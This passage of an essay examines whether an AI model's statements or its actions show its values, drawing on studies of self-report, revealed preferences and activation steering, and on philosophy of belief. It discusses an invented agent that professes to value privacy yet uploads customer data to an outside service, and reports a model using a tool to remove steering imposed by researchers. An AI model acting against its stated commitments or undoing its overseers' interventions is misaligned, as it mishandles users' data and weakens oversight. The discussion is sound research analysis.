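| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Some of the improvement may come from the 2,000 conversations, which show the persona in use, or simply from more training. The classifier also measured the models' manner rather than their choices. When asked where to buy steroids, models with several of the personas all declined, differing only in tone.

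Training a model on true descriptions of itself can make its later self-descriptions more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues first trained two models on choices made with random weights for 100 fictional characters. They then trained the models on correct reports of those weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between stated and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 in GPT-4o-mini. For new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, it rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation reported for people is about 0.80.

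Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they trained models on records of their own behaviour in safety tests. The models learned to predict the behaviour in the records, but their predictions of other behaviours did not broadly improve. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

The key question is whether training makes a model's statement of a value depend on its having that value. Training on correct reports of many different weights encourages this, because the correct answer changes from case to case, whereas training on flattering sentences does not teach the model to say anything different when the value is absent.

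### What models name as their reason

Most models that people use have not been trained to report their own weights correctly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how well such models identify what drove a particular choice. They asked four models, each in two settings, to choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, and neither option was better on every attribute. The model gave its choice and then named the attribute that it said had mattered most.

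The researchers fitted a statistical model to each language model's choices on 400 problems:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage over B on attribute $f$, measured in levels, and $\beta_f$ is the fitted weight of that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8. If A is one level better on efficacy and B is two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 in favour of A and safety 1.6 in favour of B. If the options are otherwise equal, the fitted model predicts B, with safety as the driver of the choice.

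On 100 new problems, the fitted model predicted 80.4% of choices. The language models named the attribute inferred to have driven the choice 61.0% of the time. Their answers weren't arbitrary. When the researchers replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border, the models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

The gap between 80% and 61% arises partly because Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favoured the *predicted* option. When the prediction was wrong, a sensible explanation of the actual choice couldn't match the driver. Among correct predictions, the match rate could be as high as 76% (61.0 out of 80.4). But some matches were easy. If the researchers sampled the levels evenly, about a quarter of problems gave each option exactly one advantage, leaving only one sensible attribute to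 name.

Freedman and Toni also compared the attribute the model named with the one that contributed most to the option it chose. The two differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed most equally, and 11% of the time where the top attribute had the clearest lead. Many of the mismatches were therefore cases where the top attributes were nearly tied, and asking for a single most important one forces a somewhat arbitrary answer.

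For 314 mismatches, the researchers removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36.0%. Some choices would have changed anyway, since models often answered differently when given the same problem again in another order. But the two figures suggest that the inferred driver usually mattered more, and that the named attribute often mattered too.

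All of this evidence comes from prompts and answers, not from observing the driver inside the network. Freedman and Toni call the driver an "operational reconstruction" of the decision. Different internal mechanisms could produce choices that fit the same weights, so the results don't establish that safety is an operative value of any of these models.

### Costs stated and costs implied

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models choose, for each patient, whether to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In separate prompts, they asked how likely the illness was and how bad the model considered a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral.

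They needed the probabilities because, as with the upload, a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose a model thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient is ill, and says that missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Ruling out the illness has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and diagnosing it has one of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$. If the model rules it out anyway, it is acting as if a missed illness were less than four times as bad. But if it thought the chance was only 5%, the same choice would fit the ratio it stated.

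Yamin and colleagues inferred each model's costs from all its choices, then counted how many of its decisions fitted the inferred costs and how many fitted the stated ones.

| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the particular patient | Costs inferred from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
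| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

All the models tended to overstate how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, compared with what their choices implied. The inferred costs had an advantage over the stated ones because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were used to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time in some of the tasks, and a very low cost of deferral is enough to reproduce that. For Llama, the inferred costs explained the decisions hardly any better than the costs it stated for each patient.

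The stated costs still look like poor descriptions of how most of these models decide. However, the inferred costs also rely on the probabilities the models stated about the patient. Yamin and colleagues checked that adding noise to these probabilities barely changed the results, but their test of a model's stated values still depends on trusting them.

### Words that change a later choice

In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the model gave its reason after choosing, so the reason could not have affected the choice. A statement made before a choice can help to cause it. When Yamin and colleagues added models' own earlier probability estimates to the prompts, the models deferred less, and the share of decisions consistent with a single set of inferred costs rose to between 85% and 100%.

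But a transcript doesn't show everything that carries over from earlier text. When a model processes a token, it stores some of the results in a cache and uses them, through attention, to process later tokens. If researchers steer the model while it processes a passage, the cache will differ even if the words are the same. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this to separate the effect of a model's words from the effect of the hidden states behind them.

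The researchers built a steering direction from passages describing good and bad states, such as serenity and dread. A model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. The researchers steered it only during its visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. By reprocessing the transcripts, they could steer the writing and the building of the cache separately.

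| Steering while the model wrote | Steering while it built the cache | What can affect the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The words and the hidden states |
| Yes | No | The words alone |
| No | Yes | The hidden states alone |

In OLMo-2-32B, the model that Berg and Kaiser studied most closely, steering influenced choices through both the model's words and its cache. Positive steering produced more cheerful descriptions, which made the model favour the zone even when it reprocessed them without steering. More positive steering also made the model favour the zone when the words came from unsteered writing and only the cache differed.

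In one such session, the odds of choosing the steered zone were about 6 to 1 without steering and 34 to 1 with it. The model picked that zone both times, so an observer who looked only at the choice would have seen no difference.

The effect of hidden states was robust in five of the seven models: OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B. It was not robust in Qwen3-32B, where it appeared only when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, or in Gemma-3-27B, where it shrank at the highest doses. In the other five models, asking which zone to avoid reversed the effect, so the steering wasn't simply making one name more likely.

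The model seems to have associated the state with the zone rather than with its view of itself. When the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much. In addition, the choices were between meaningless names, and the steering concerned good and bad feelings, not values such as privacy. These results therefore don't establish that an avowal would affect a serious choice in the same way.

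Berg and Kaiser also found that training created much of the link between these states and choices. In an early version of OLMo, before any training as an assistant, the hidden states had almost no effect on choices. The effect emerged mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The direction for good and bad states had hardly changed, but it now influenced what the model chose. If training can make a choice depend on a state that was already there, we have no reason to dismiss a choice or an avowal as evidence just because it was trained.

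In another experiment, OLMo could use a tool to remove steering that the researchers had imposed. It did so on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with 4 to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in random directions. In one conversation, the model called the tool in the same turn as it wrote that it had no personal experiences. It had written much the same before the steering began. The denial may well be true, but it didn't change with the steering, so we can't use it to infer the state that led to the tool call.

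### When an avowal helps to cause the action

Suppose the agent keeps the contact list on the firm's computer in 40% of ordinary runs. When someone first asks about privacy and the agent answers that it ranks privacy above convenience, it keeps the list there in 65% of runs. Researchers then leave the question in place but replace the answer with a neutral one, and the figure falls to 42%. In this invented case, nearly all of the question's effect on the action passes through the avowal. (Strictly, the mediator is the internal state that the model computes when it processes the avowal's words.)

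The model's statement and action would then agree partly because it had made the statement, so this agreement would be weak evidence that the model valued privacy beforehand. Someone who tested both in one conversation would conclude that the model acts as it says it will 65% of the time, but a firm that starts every task in a fresh conversation should expect it to do so 40% of the time.

A model's statement of its values might affect its choices just as much if someone else had written it. *The Quine Test* (2026) tests descriptions of a model as scripts for its choices, and finds no advantage for the model's own descriptions over an observer's when the model and observer have the same information and prompt. If the same is true of statements about values, "I rank privacy above convenience" may affect the agent in much the same way as an instruction from the firm to protect privacy. But when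 Mahajan and colleagues added models' own rankings of values to the models' instructions, many of the models' choices became less consistent with those rankings.

Privacy could still help produce the agent's choices while its statement that it values privacy is in the conversation, but whether privacy is a lasting value depends on what the agent does in other conversations. If it protects data only when someone has asked about privacy, this looks more like following an instruction. But if it reliably brings up privacy whenever a task involves personal data, and then acts on what it has said, that is a lasting tendency too. People sometimes keep a resolution partly because they announced it, and few would conclude that they never held it.

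In such a model, avowals often change the action, so it would be a mistake to treat only the action as real evidence and dismiss the avowal as mere talk. Even when the agent avows that it values privacy and then uploads the list, the avowal may have made the upload less likely, just as the state V did. A developer who trained the model to stop talking about its values, believing that such talk proves nothing, might make it handle data worse.

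In the original case, what the agent told the user could not have affected its action by being in the prompt, because the user's question and the firm's task were in separate conversations. A statement made in one conversation can influence an action in another if developers train the model on it, as Maiya and colleagues did with their models' descriptions of themselves. If the agent's developer had trained it on its statements about privacy, those statements could have shaped both what it told the user and how it handled the list, and neither would be an independent check on the other.

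## Do theories of what it is to hold a value favour actions or statements?

When the same training has shaped both what a model says about privacy and how it handles a contact list, finding more causes may not tell us which of the two shows what it values. That may depend on what it means to value something. Philosophers have long debated what to say about people whose words and conduct conflict, but they have mostly asked what such people believe rather than what they value.

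### Can speech and action both define belief?

People generally say what they believe, and their beliefs generally guide what they do. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne argues that these links can't both be part of what belief is. Suppose someone on a glass bridge over the Grand Canyon sincerely says it will hold them, but trembles and hurries across. If belief by definition shows in speech, they believe they are safe, but if belief by definition guides action, they seem to believe they are in danger.

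Intellectualists hold that sincere assertion and conscious judgement determine what a person believes. One of their arguments is that belief responds to evidence. If the staff warned the visitor about the glass, the visitor would stop saying the bridge was safe, but no assurance from the staff would stop the trembling.

Marley-Payne replies that speech responds to evidence only inconsistently, and that conduct often responds to it too. A teenager may accept career advice from his friends but ignore the same advice from his family. A baseball fielder who can't say where the ball will land still runs to the right place. Marley-Payne therefore prefers an account based on action, in which a state is a belief if it is sufficiently sophisticated and guides action in the right way.

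This account does not favour actions over statements, because Marley-Payne assumes that assertion is a type of action. The state behind saying "the bridge will hold me" therefore guides an action too. One reader objected that some beliefs may never affect anything except speech, such as a view about whether God is the only real cause of events. Marley-Payne answered that the states behind speech and those behind other conduct are both beliefs. So the visitor has two conflicting beliefs, and neither has priority. The causal criterion gives a similar result if assertions count as choices.

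In a commentary published with the paper, Keith Frankish questions whether the two states divide into one for speech and one for action. He discusses Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but expects less of her black students. Her egalitarian view can lead her to act, for example by campaigning for fair grading, and her bias can affect what she says, as when she remarks that a particular student isn't very bright. Frankish thinks the real difference is that the egalitarian view guides her only when she consciously recalls it, while the bias works by default.

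A model might similarly protect personal data whenever something in the prompt points to privacy, and otherwise do whatever is quickest. Its considered answers and tool calls would then agree with each other but conflict with its hasty ones.

Marley-Payne suggests in reply that people believe things relative to a task. If values work the same way, a model could value privacy relative to answering questions but not relative to cleaning up lists. This would fit the finding that a steering direction built from one risk game hardly worked in another. But people usually ask about a model's values to predict what it will do in untested tasks, and they could predict little from values tied to single tasks.

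### Judging an attitude by how someone lives

In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) makes a more direct case for conduct. He imagines Daniel, a graduate student who says with complete sincerity that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professionals. Daniel tips generously and argues the point with his uncle. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and when he tries to be nice to a man clearing tables at a diner, he is condescending.

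Schwitzgebel thinks the word "belief" is loose enough that the facts about Daniel allow us to say either that he believes in equal respect or that he doesn't. Philosophers therefore have a choice about how to use the word. Because belief is one of their most important concepts, he argues, they should use it for the most important thing it could plausibly refer to. He thinks this is how someone generally acts and reacts, which matters more than what they would endorse on reflection. He adds that this usage makes it harder for people to congratulate themselves on fine opinions that they don't live by.

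The difficulty, as Schwitzgebel himself points out, is that we use talk about belief both to tell others what someone would say and to explain and predict what they do. If a friend asks Daniel whether he believes that low-paid workers deserve equal respect, answering "it's complicated" would give the wrong impression. Schwitzgebel accepts this drawback and suggests calling Daniel's considered view a "judgement". He doesn't object in principle to philosophers reserving "belief" for considered views and studying the rest of a person's conduct under another name, but he doubts that they would give that conduct enough attention.

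That concession makes the argument depend on what we want to use the word "values" for. The firm with the contact list mainly needs to predict what its agent will do with files. Someone who consults a model about a moral problem may care more about which considerations it would defend. Both could agree on every fact about the model and still use the word differently.

Schwitzgebel's view also doesn't put actions above statements as such. Sincere statements are part of how someone lives, and he suggests they may deserve "half or quarter credit". A chatbot mostly talks, so its statements would be a large part of the pattern.

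The pragmatic view is in one respect more demanding than the causal criterion. Schwitzgebel requires a model's conduct as a whole to fit the attitude, while the causal criterion requires only that the value contribute to the model's choices. In the invented example, privacy was an operative value because of the state V, but few people would say that a model lives by privacy if it uploads the list more often than not. Schwitzgebel favours the overall pattern because of a judgement about what matters to us, and that judgement does not follow from the causal criterion.

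### What changes when the question is about values

Some of these arguments are weaker when applied to values. If Ben has read that a bridge is closed but drives towards it anyway, he has forgotten the closure rather than weighed it against something else. But an agent that uploads a contact list may be giving privacy real weight and speed slightly more. Values compete with one another in a way that beliefs usually don't, so acting against a professed value is weaker evidence that someone lacks that value than acting against a professed belief is that they lack that belief.

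The argument from evidence also changes when it is applied to values. There may be no fact for a value to match, but values can still respond to reasons and experience. Marley-Payne gives the example of Rich, who says that there is nothing objectionable about eating meat. No description of the meat industry changes his mind, but a visit to a slaughterhouse would. What Rich is willing to say about eating meat responds to some kinds of experience and not to others, and the same is probably true of his habits.

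"I believe that death is bad, but that belief is false" sounds close to a contradiction, whereas "I care about status, but I wish I didn't" is an ordinary thing to say. People often recognise that something moves them and still reject it. Some philosophers conclude that being moved by something is not enough to value it.

### Valuing as endorsement

The best-known example is a drug addict who wants the drug and hates wanting it. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes a first-order desire, such as wanting the drug, from a second-order desire, which is about one's own desires. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to prevail. Frankfurt says that by wanting this, the addict identifies with the desire to abstain, even if he takes the drug.

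In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), David Lewis proposes that to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who desires a drug but doesn't desire to desire it therefore doesn't value it. On this definition, someone can take the drug every day and still value sobriety.

This seems to favour statements. An addict's behaviour mostly shows the craving, and the simplest way to find out what the addict endorses is to ask. Likewise, an agent might upload the list because of a strong tendency to finish quickly, but reject that tendency when asked about it.

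Gary Watson argued against Frankfurt in "Free Agency" (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire. It gives the addict one more competing motive, and we still need a reason to treat that motive as more truly the addict's own than the others. Frankfurt answered a related worry, that there could be ever higher orders of desire, by saying that someone who identifies decisively with a desire settles the question at every higher level. But this answer relies on a decisive commitment, and a desire about a desire need not be one.

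Watson instead bases values on judgements about what is good. He describes a mother who suddenly feels an urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees nothing good in doing it, and the urge is not part of what she values. For Watson, people's values are the principles and aims that, when calm and not deceiving themselves, they would say make up a good and defensible life.

This definition comes close to making avowals authoritative, but its conditions exclude many of them. A person who praises honesty to impress an employer isn't stating their values in Watson's sense. Neither is a model whose claim to value privacy comes from a state that represents the user's approval, as the invented state S might. In all three theories, the endorsement is what has authority. A statement has that authority only if the endorsement produced it, and whether it did is a causal question.

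Actions can also show endorsement. An addict who values sobriety might check into a clinic or ask a friend to hold their money. An AI agent that keeps notes for its future sessions might write itself a rule never to send personal data to outside services. Writing that rule would be an action, and it could be better evidence of endorsement than an answer in a chat because it would restrict what the agent does later.

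Researchers could in principle look for such a state and measure its effects, but the causal criterion doesn't require one. The addict's craving represents the drug as something to pursue and helps to produce the addict's choices, so it would pass the test on a broad reading. Someone who thinks the craving isn't a value has to add a requirement that values be endorsed. This seems reasonable for people, because otherwise every compulsion would be a value. It is less clear whether current models endorse some of their tendencies and reject others, or only produce the kind of sentences people use to endorse or reject theirs.

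An endorsement that had no influence at all would fail the causal criterion. Watson, following Plato, holds that judging something good is itself a source of motivation, so he wouldn't expect a person's values to have no influence. His view requires only that other motives can override them.

### Huckleberry Finn

Endorsement looks less attractive as an account of holding a value when people endorse something terrible. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn helps Jim escape from slavery and begins to feel guilty. Huck has grown up believing that Jim is the property of Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe to do it. Two armed men looking for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck says the man is white and lets them think there is smallpox on board.

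Jonathan Bennett discusses this episode in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974). He describes a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which every argument Huck can think of supports the bad morality. Huck never concludes that slavery is wrong. He thinks he has done wrong through weakness and decides not to bother with morality in future.

On an endorsement theory, Huck seems to value respect for property, and his protection of Jim is a lapse. Many readers find this hard to accept because they think Huck cares about Jim and that the lie shows it. Nomy Arpaly defends a view of this kind in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2002), arguing that Huck acts as he does because he has come to see Jim as a person, though he couldn't state this as a principle. Schwitzgebel also mentions cases like Huck's, in which someone acts admirably despite endorsing ugly views, as a reason not to define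 attitudes by endorsement.

Defenders of endorsement can reply that Huck has a good heart without having good values, because caring about someone is different from judging that the person's freedom is worth protecting. Bennett's description leaves room for this reply, since he treats sympathy as a feeling and not as a moral judgement. The reply is consistent, but it means that we would learn more about what kind of person Huck is from his feelings than from his values.

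Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who admitted that mass murder was hard on the men who carried it out and praised them for going through with it. If decent feelings were enough to show what someone values, we might have to credit Himmler and his men with decent values that they suppressed, which hardly anyone would do. People judge both Huck and Himmler by what they did, which is some support for putting conduct first. But people may be judging whether each man deserves praise or blame, and someone can deserve blame for an act that went against part of what they valued.

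Huck's principle and his sympathy are both operative values under the causal criterion, if he has internal states representing each, because both helped to produce his choices. His principle got him into the canoe, and his sympathy made him lie to the men. We can use the criterion to work out which had more influence at a given moment, but not to show that his real values are the ones he acted on in the end, or the ones he would defend.

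Huck protects Jim by telling two men with guns that Jim is white, so his deed is also a statement. The conflict in this case is therefore between what Huck would say about his principles and what he says to the men. What he tells them counts as an action because he uses it to protect Jim.

A model could be in Huck's position. Suppose its training has taught it to say that the firm's instructions always come first, but it refuses when the firm tells it to hand over customers' medical details. A developer who judged the model's values only by what it says would miss a concern for the customers, while one who looked only at the refusal would miss a principle that might prevail next time, as Huck's nearly did.

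### When an avowal is a commitment

On the views discussed so far, an avowal is evidence of something else, such as an internal state or an endorsement. Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that this leaves out the main thing an avowal does. If someone asks me whether I believe it will rain, I normally answer this question about myself by looking at the sky and making up my mind about the weather, not by looking at my own past behaviour. Moran thinks this explains first-person authority, the special standing that people's statements about their own attitudes normally have.

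He contrasts this with a person in psychoanalysis who learns that she feels betrayed by someone. She may fully accept the analyst's evidence for the feeling, but conclude that the person didn't actually betray her. She can report the feeling, as she might report someone else's, but she can't avow it. Avowing it would commit her to a view about what happened, which she would have to defend or give up if challenged.

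On this account, "I value privacy" can express a conclusion about how much privacy matters. If the speaker then uploads a list of personal details, they have failed to act on that conclusion. The statement may still have been true, since people can fail to act on conclusions they have reached, just as they can break resolutions they have made.

The obvious objection is that people's attitudes don't always follow their conclusions. Daniel has concluded that low-paid workers deserve equal respect, but he still condescends to them. His avowal shows what position he takes in an argument but is a poor guide to how he will treat a waiter. Moran can reply that Daniel is partly estranged from his own attitudes, like the person in psychoanalysis. People have authority over their attitudes only to the extent that those attitudes respond to their reasoning, and Daniel's reactions mostly don't.

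This reply makes first-person authority depend on a causal fact that researchers could test in a model, such as whether its reasoning about privacy affects how it handles data. But even a strong effect wouldn't amount to a commitment, just as thinking about food makes people hungry without committing them to being hungry.

A language model would probably need several things for its avowal to commit it to anything:

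- **It reaches the avowal by considering the subject.** If the model only predicts its own behaviour or repeats a phrase from training, it hasn't made up its mind. Researchers could change the reasons, for example by telling it that the customers had already published their details, and check whether its answer changes in a sensible way.
- **Its conclusion affects later choices.** The weights could produce the same conclusion whenever privacy comes up, or the model could carry the conclusion forward in a memory. A conclusion that disappears at the end of the conversation can guide nothing afterwards.
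- **It treats a conflict as something to resolve.** When someone shows the model the record of the upload, it should correct its conduct, withdraw the avowal or explain why the case was an exception. It should also behave accordingly afterwards, since an apology is easy to learn as a phrase.

The need for continuity is a problem for many agents. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that current agents typically start each session with no lasting memory and with goals that a user has set. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, the session that praised privacy to a user and the session that uploaded the list were two agents, and neither was inconsistent. The first agent's avowal couldn't commit the second to anything, just as one employee's resolution doesn't bind a colleague.

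That seems hasty in the case of the contact list, because both sessions used the same weights, and the question about the model's values was about a standing tendency in those weights. But it does show that someone who holds a model to its word has to specify what they are holding to it, which could be one conversation, a persona that appears in many conversations, or the whole trained network. The firm could also adopt the model's statement as its own policy, but then the commitment would be the firm's.

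If a model met these conditions, its avowals would have an authority that its uploads lack, because an avowal would set a standard for what the model ought to do later in order to be consistent. The causal criterion does not account for this authority, because a state can help to produce a choice without making any choice correct or incorrect.

### Attitudes that fall in between

All of these views are attempts to settle which side of a divided person counts. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the earlier paper that the Juliet example comes from, Schwitzgebel argues that in many cases neither side does. On his account, to believe something is to have a cluster of tendencies. Someone who believes that the ice on a lake is thin will say so, skate warily, warn others and imagine falling in. A person who has only some of these tendencies is accurately described as in between believing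 and not believing.

Schwitzgebel compares this answer with four others.

| View | Does Juliet believe that the races are equally intelligent? | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgement decides | Yes | Habits and quick reactions also respond to evidence, and judgements often don't, so no clean line separates them |
| Conduct decides | No | This ignores what she concludes when she thinks carefully and which side she takes in an argument |
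| Belief shifts with the situation | Yes in a debate, no in the classroom | This gives no answer about her general attitude, for instance while she is mowing the lawn |
| She holds both beliefs | Yes, and she also believes the opposite | This is confusing until someone explains in which respects she believes each, and the explanation is then enough |

He compares Juliet to a computer that is stable except just after a print job. It is fair to tell a friend who wants to borrow it to print a dissertation that "it isn't stable", and to tell a child who wants to play games on it on a plane that "it's stable". Someone describing the computer carefully would say when it crashes instead of calling it stable or unstable.

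The same treatment works well for the agent with the contact list. If we knew how often it claims to value privacy, how often it protects the data and which situations make protection more likely, we might learn nothing more from being told whether it "really" values privacy.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, object that describing tendencies doesn't explain them. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. Similarly, they argue, a tendency to behave in some way produces no behaviour until a mental event occurs, such as the activation of a representation. If representations cause behaviour, they should also be what beliefs consist of.

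Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support this with a card-sorting experiment. People are faster and make fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions select the same cards. They think the difference comes from how people represent the task, because the second representation contains negations that take time to process. Saying only that people tend to sort more slowly under the second instruction would restate the result without explaining it.

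They hold that someone like Juliet stores contradictory beliefs in separate parts of memory. She draws on the egalitarian one when she speaks and plans, and on the racist one in quick, low-level behaviour. Both are beliefs in the full sense, and there is a definite fact about what she has stored, even if ordinary language describes it badly.

Schwitzgebel had considered a view like this and replied that a representation somewhere in the mind isn't automatically a belief. The early stages of vision, for example, contain many representations that nobody believes. To be a belief, a representation has to connect widely enough with the rest of a person's thinking, and each of Juliet's two representations may do so only in part. She would then still be in between, even if we had a complete map of her memory. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that a stored representation can be more or less accessible,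 and to more or fewer mental systems. So the disagreement is partly about whether to call the stored item or its wider influence a "belief".

Researchers can investigate this more directly in a language model than in Juliet. If the fragmented picture fits, they should find one state that represents privacy as important and affects how the model answers questions, and another that represents it as unimportant and affects how the model does tasks. The models that chose well for fictitious shoppers but described the choices badly fit this picture in one respect, since different layers mattered for making the choices and for describing them. But separate layers don't show that a model stores two contradictory values, because it could have one value that its machinery for answering questions doesn't access.

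The causal criterion is closest to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, because both require a representation that plays a causal role. Their comparison with the glass also fits a language model, whose tendencies have no effect until it receives a prompt. But their theory gives priority to neither actions nor statements, because it counts the beliefs behind both. Schwitzgebel's view is a rival to the criterion because it doesn't require a representation. Indirect effects vary in size, though, so someone who accepts the criterion can still say that a model values privacy only to some degree.

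### Making sense of everything a model does

Interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, holds that a system's beliefs and desires are whichever ones best make sense of its behaviour as a whole, so interpretationists don't look for a particular stored item. An interpreter has to assign beliefs and desires together, because each affects what the other explains. Speech is part of the behaviour, so an interpretation that dismissed everything a model said would leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

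In the contact list case, an interpreter might suppose that the model values privacy and mistook the web service for the firm's own. Or they might suppose that the model mainly wants to please whoever it is dealing with, so it told the user what they wanted to hear and gave the firm a quick result. Both explanations fit the two original outputs, but they predict different behaviour if the model knows who owns the service, or if a user admits to finding privacy rules annoying.

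Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models behave richly enough for this kind of interpretation. They don't think producing mostly text rules it out, since a person who only ever sent and received text could still have beliefs and desires. They also point to models that adjust their offers in bargaining games and to coding agents that make a plan, test their work and revise it. However, they worry that models' behaviour is unstable. One possible response is that a lasting goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the variation, in which case some of the model's statements would be lies.

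A common objection to interpretationism is that it ignores a model's internal workings. Two models could produce the same outputs in every situation, one because a state representing privacy guided its choices and the other because it had memorised what to do in each case. An interpreter would attribute the same values to both, but under the causal criterion only the first would value privacy. Interpretationists can reply that real models keep meeting new situations, so the second model would eventually face one for which it had no memorised response, and the two would then behave differently. But on this reply, internal evidence matters only because it helps predict behaviour, whereas under the causal criterion the internal cause is part of what it is to have the value.

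Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason for looking inside a language model. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and it is unclear that a model would care about money. For this reason, their criteria for belief include a causal requirement they call "use". They imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy walk, then changing its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

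The test works because false beliefs usually make behaviour less successful, whatever the aim. Accurate information would help an honest model inform people and a deceptive one mislead them. A test for values can't rely on success in this way, because what counts as success depends on what one values. Removing a model's concern for privacy, for example, might make it better at finishing tasks quickly and worse at protecting customers. Researchers would instead have to check whether the removal shifted the model's choices in the direction expected if it had held that value.

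Patrick Butlin's forthcoming chapter *Desire in AI*, listed on PhilPeople, considers how systems learn. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement, and similar kinds of learning are associated with desire in people and animals. If being trained this way helped to make a state a desire, that still wouldn't favour actions over statements, because developers reward models for what they say as well as what they do.

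Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that internal evidence alone can identify an attitude. Researchers often find a candidate state, check it against a list of features that beliefs or desires are supposed to have, and attribute the attitude if the state matches. The causal criterion works in much the same way. Friedman and Duede argue that different attitudes can match the same list.

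Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent. This acceptance can affect what the lawyer says and does, be coherent, and apply to many subjects, so it could satisfy most tests for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. A researcher who reads a state in only one kind of test can't tell whether it is a belief or an acceptance.

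Friedman and Duede find the same problem with desire. They cite a list of features, including dispositions to pursue something, take pleasure in it, believe it is good and notice information about it. On this account, a system desires something if it has enough of these features. Some would show mainly in what a system does and others in what it says, and the list doesn't rank them. They suspect that perfect access to a model's internal states might be neither necessary nor sufficient to settle whether it has desires.

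This is an argument for studying behaviour, including what a model says, along with internal states. It also raises the question of whether the invented state V represents a value or only a rule that the model follows because assistants in its position are supposed to.

Researchers could try to find out by telling the agent that the firm has dropped its privacy policy, while leaving the possible harm to customers unchanged. If V then no longer affected either the agent's answers about privacy or its handling of the list, privacy was probably just a rule of the job. If V still affected both, the agent would be treating the harm to customers as a reason in its own right, which is much closer to valuing their privacy.

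## How can a conflict be settled if neither has automatic priority?

Even if researchers showed that the state V represents a real concern for customers, the model would still say it values privacy in 95% of runs and protect the data in 40%. Before choosing between them, researchers should check whether the two figures conflict. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1963 that many mismatches between people's words and actions are only apparent, because some ways of expressing an attitude are much harder than others.

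### Refusing by letter and refusing in person

One of Campbell's examples was a study by the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple between 1930 and 1932. Prejudice against Chinese people was strong at the time. According to the university lecture slides *Attitudes and Behaviour*, the group visited 251 hotels, campsites, restaurants and cafés, and only one refused them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask the owners whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 who replied, 118 said no, nine were unsure and one said yes. LaPiere also got replies from 128 owners whose businesses the couple had never visited, and 113 of them said no, so the visits probably didn't cause the hostile answers.

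Campbell argued that a single attitude could explain both responses, although many people have read them as proof that attitudes don't predict behaviour. He pointed out that writing "no" in a letter is easy, while turning away a polite, well-dressed couple at the desk means making a scene. A moderately prejudiced owner would therefore refuse by letter but accept the couple in person. To contradict the single-attitude explanation, a hotel would have to refuse the couple in person and then write that it welcomed Chinese guests. Only one place refused them and only one wrote "yes", so at most one could have done both.

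That also means LaPiere's results could hardly have counted against Campbell. A better case is Ralph Minard's (1952) study of white coal miners in West Virginia, which Campbell also discussed. Minard estimated that about 20% of them treated black miners as equals both underground and in town, 20% in neither place, and 60% only underground. Equality was evidently easier in the mine. Minard described no group that was friendly in town but hostile in the mine, the pattern that one attitude couldn't explain.

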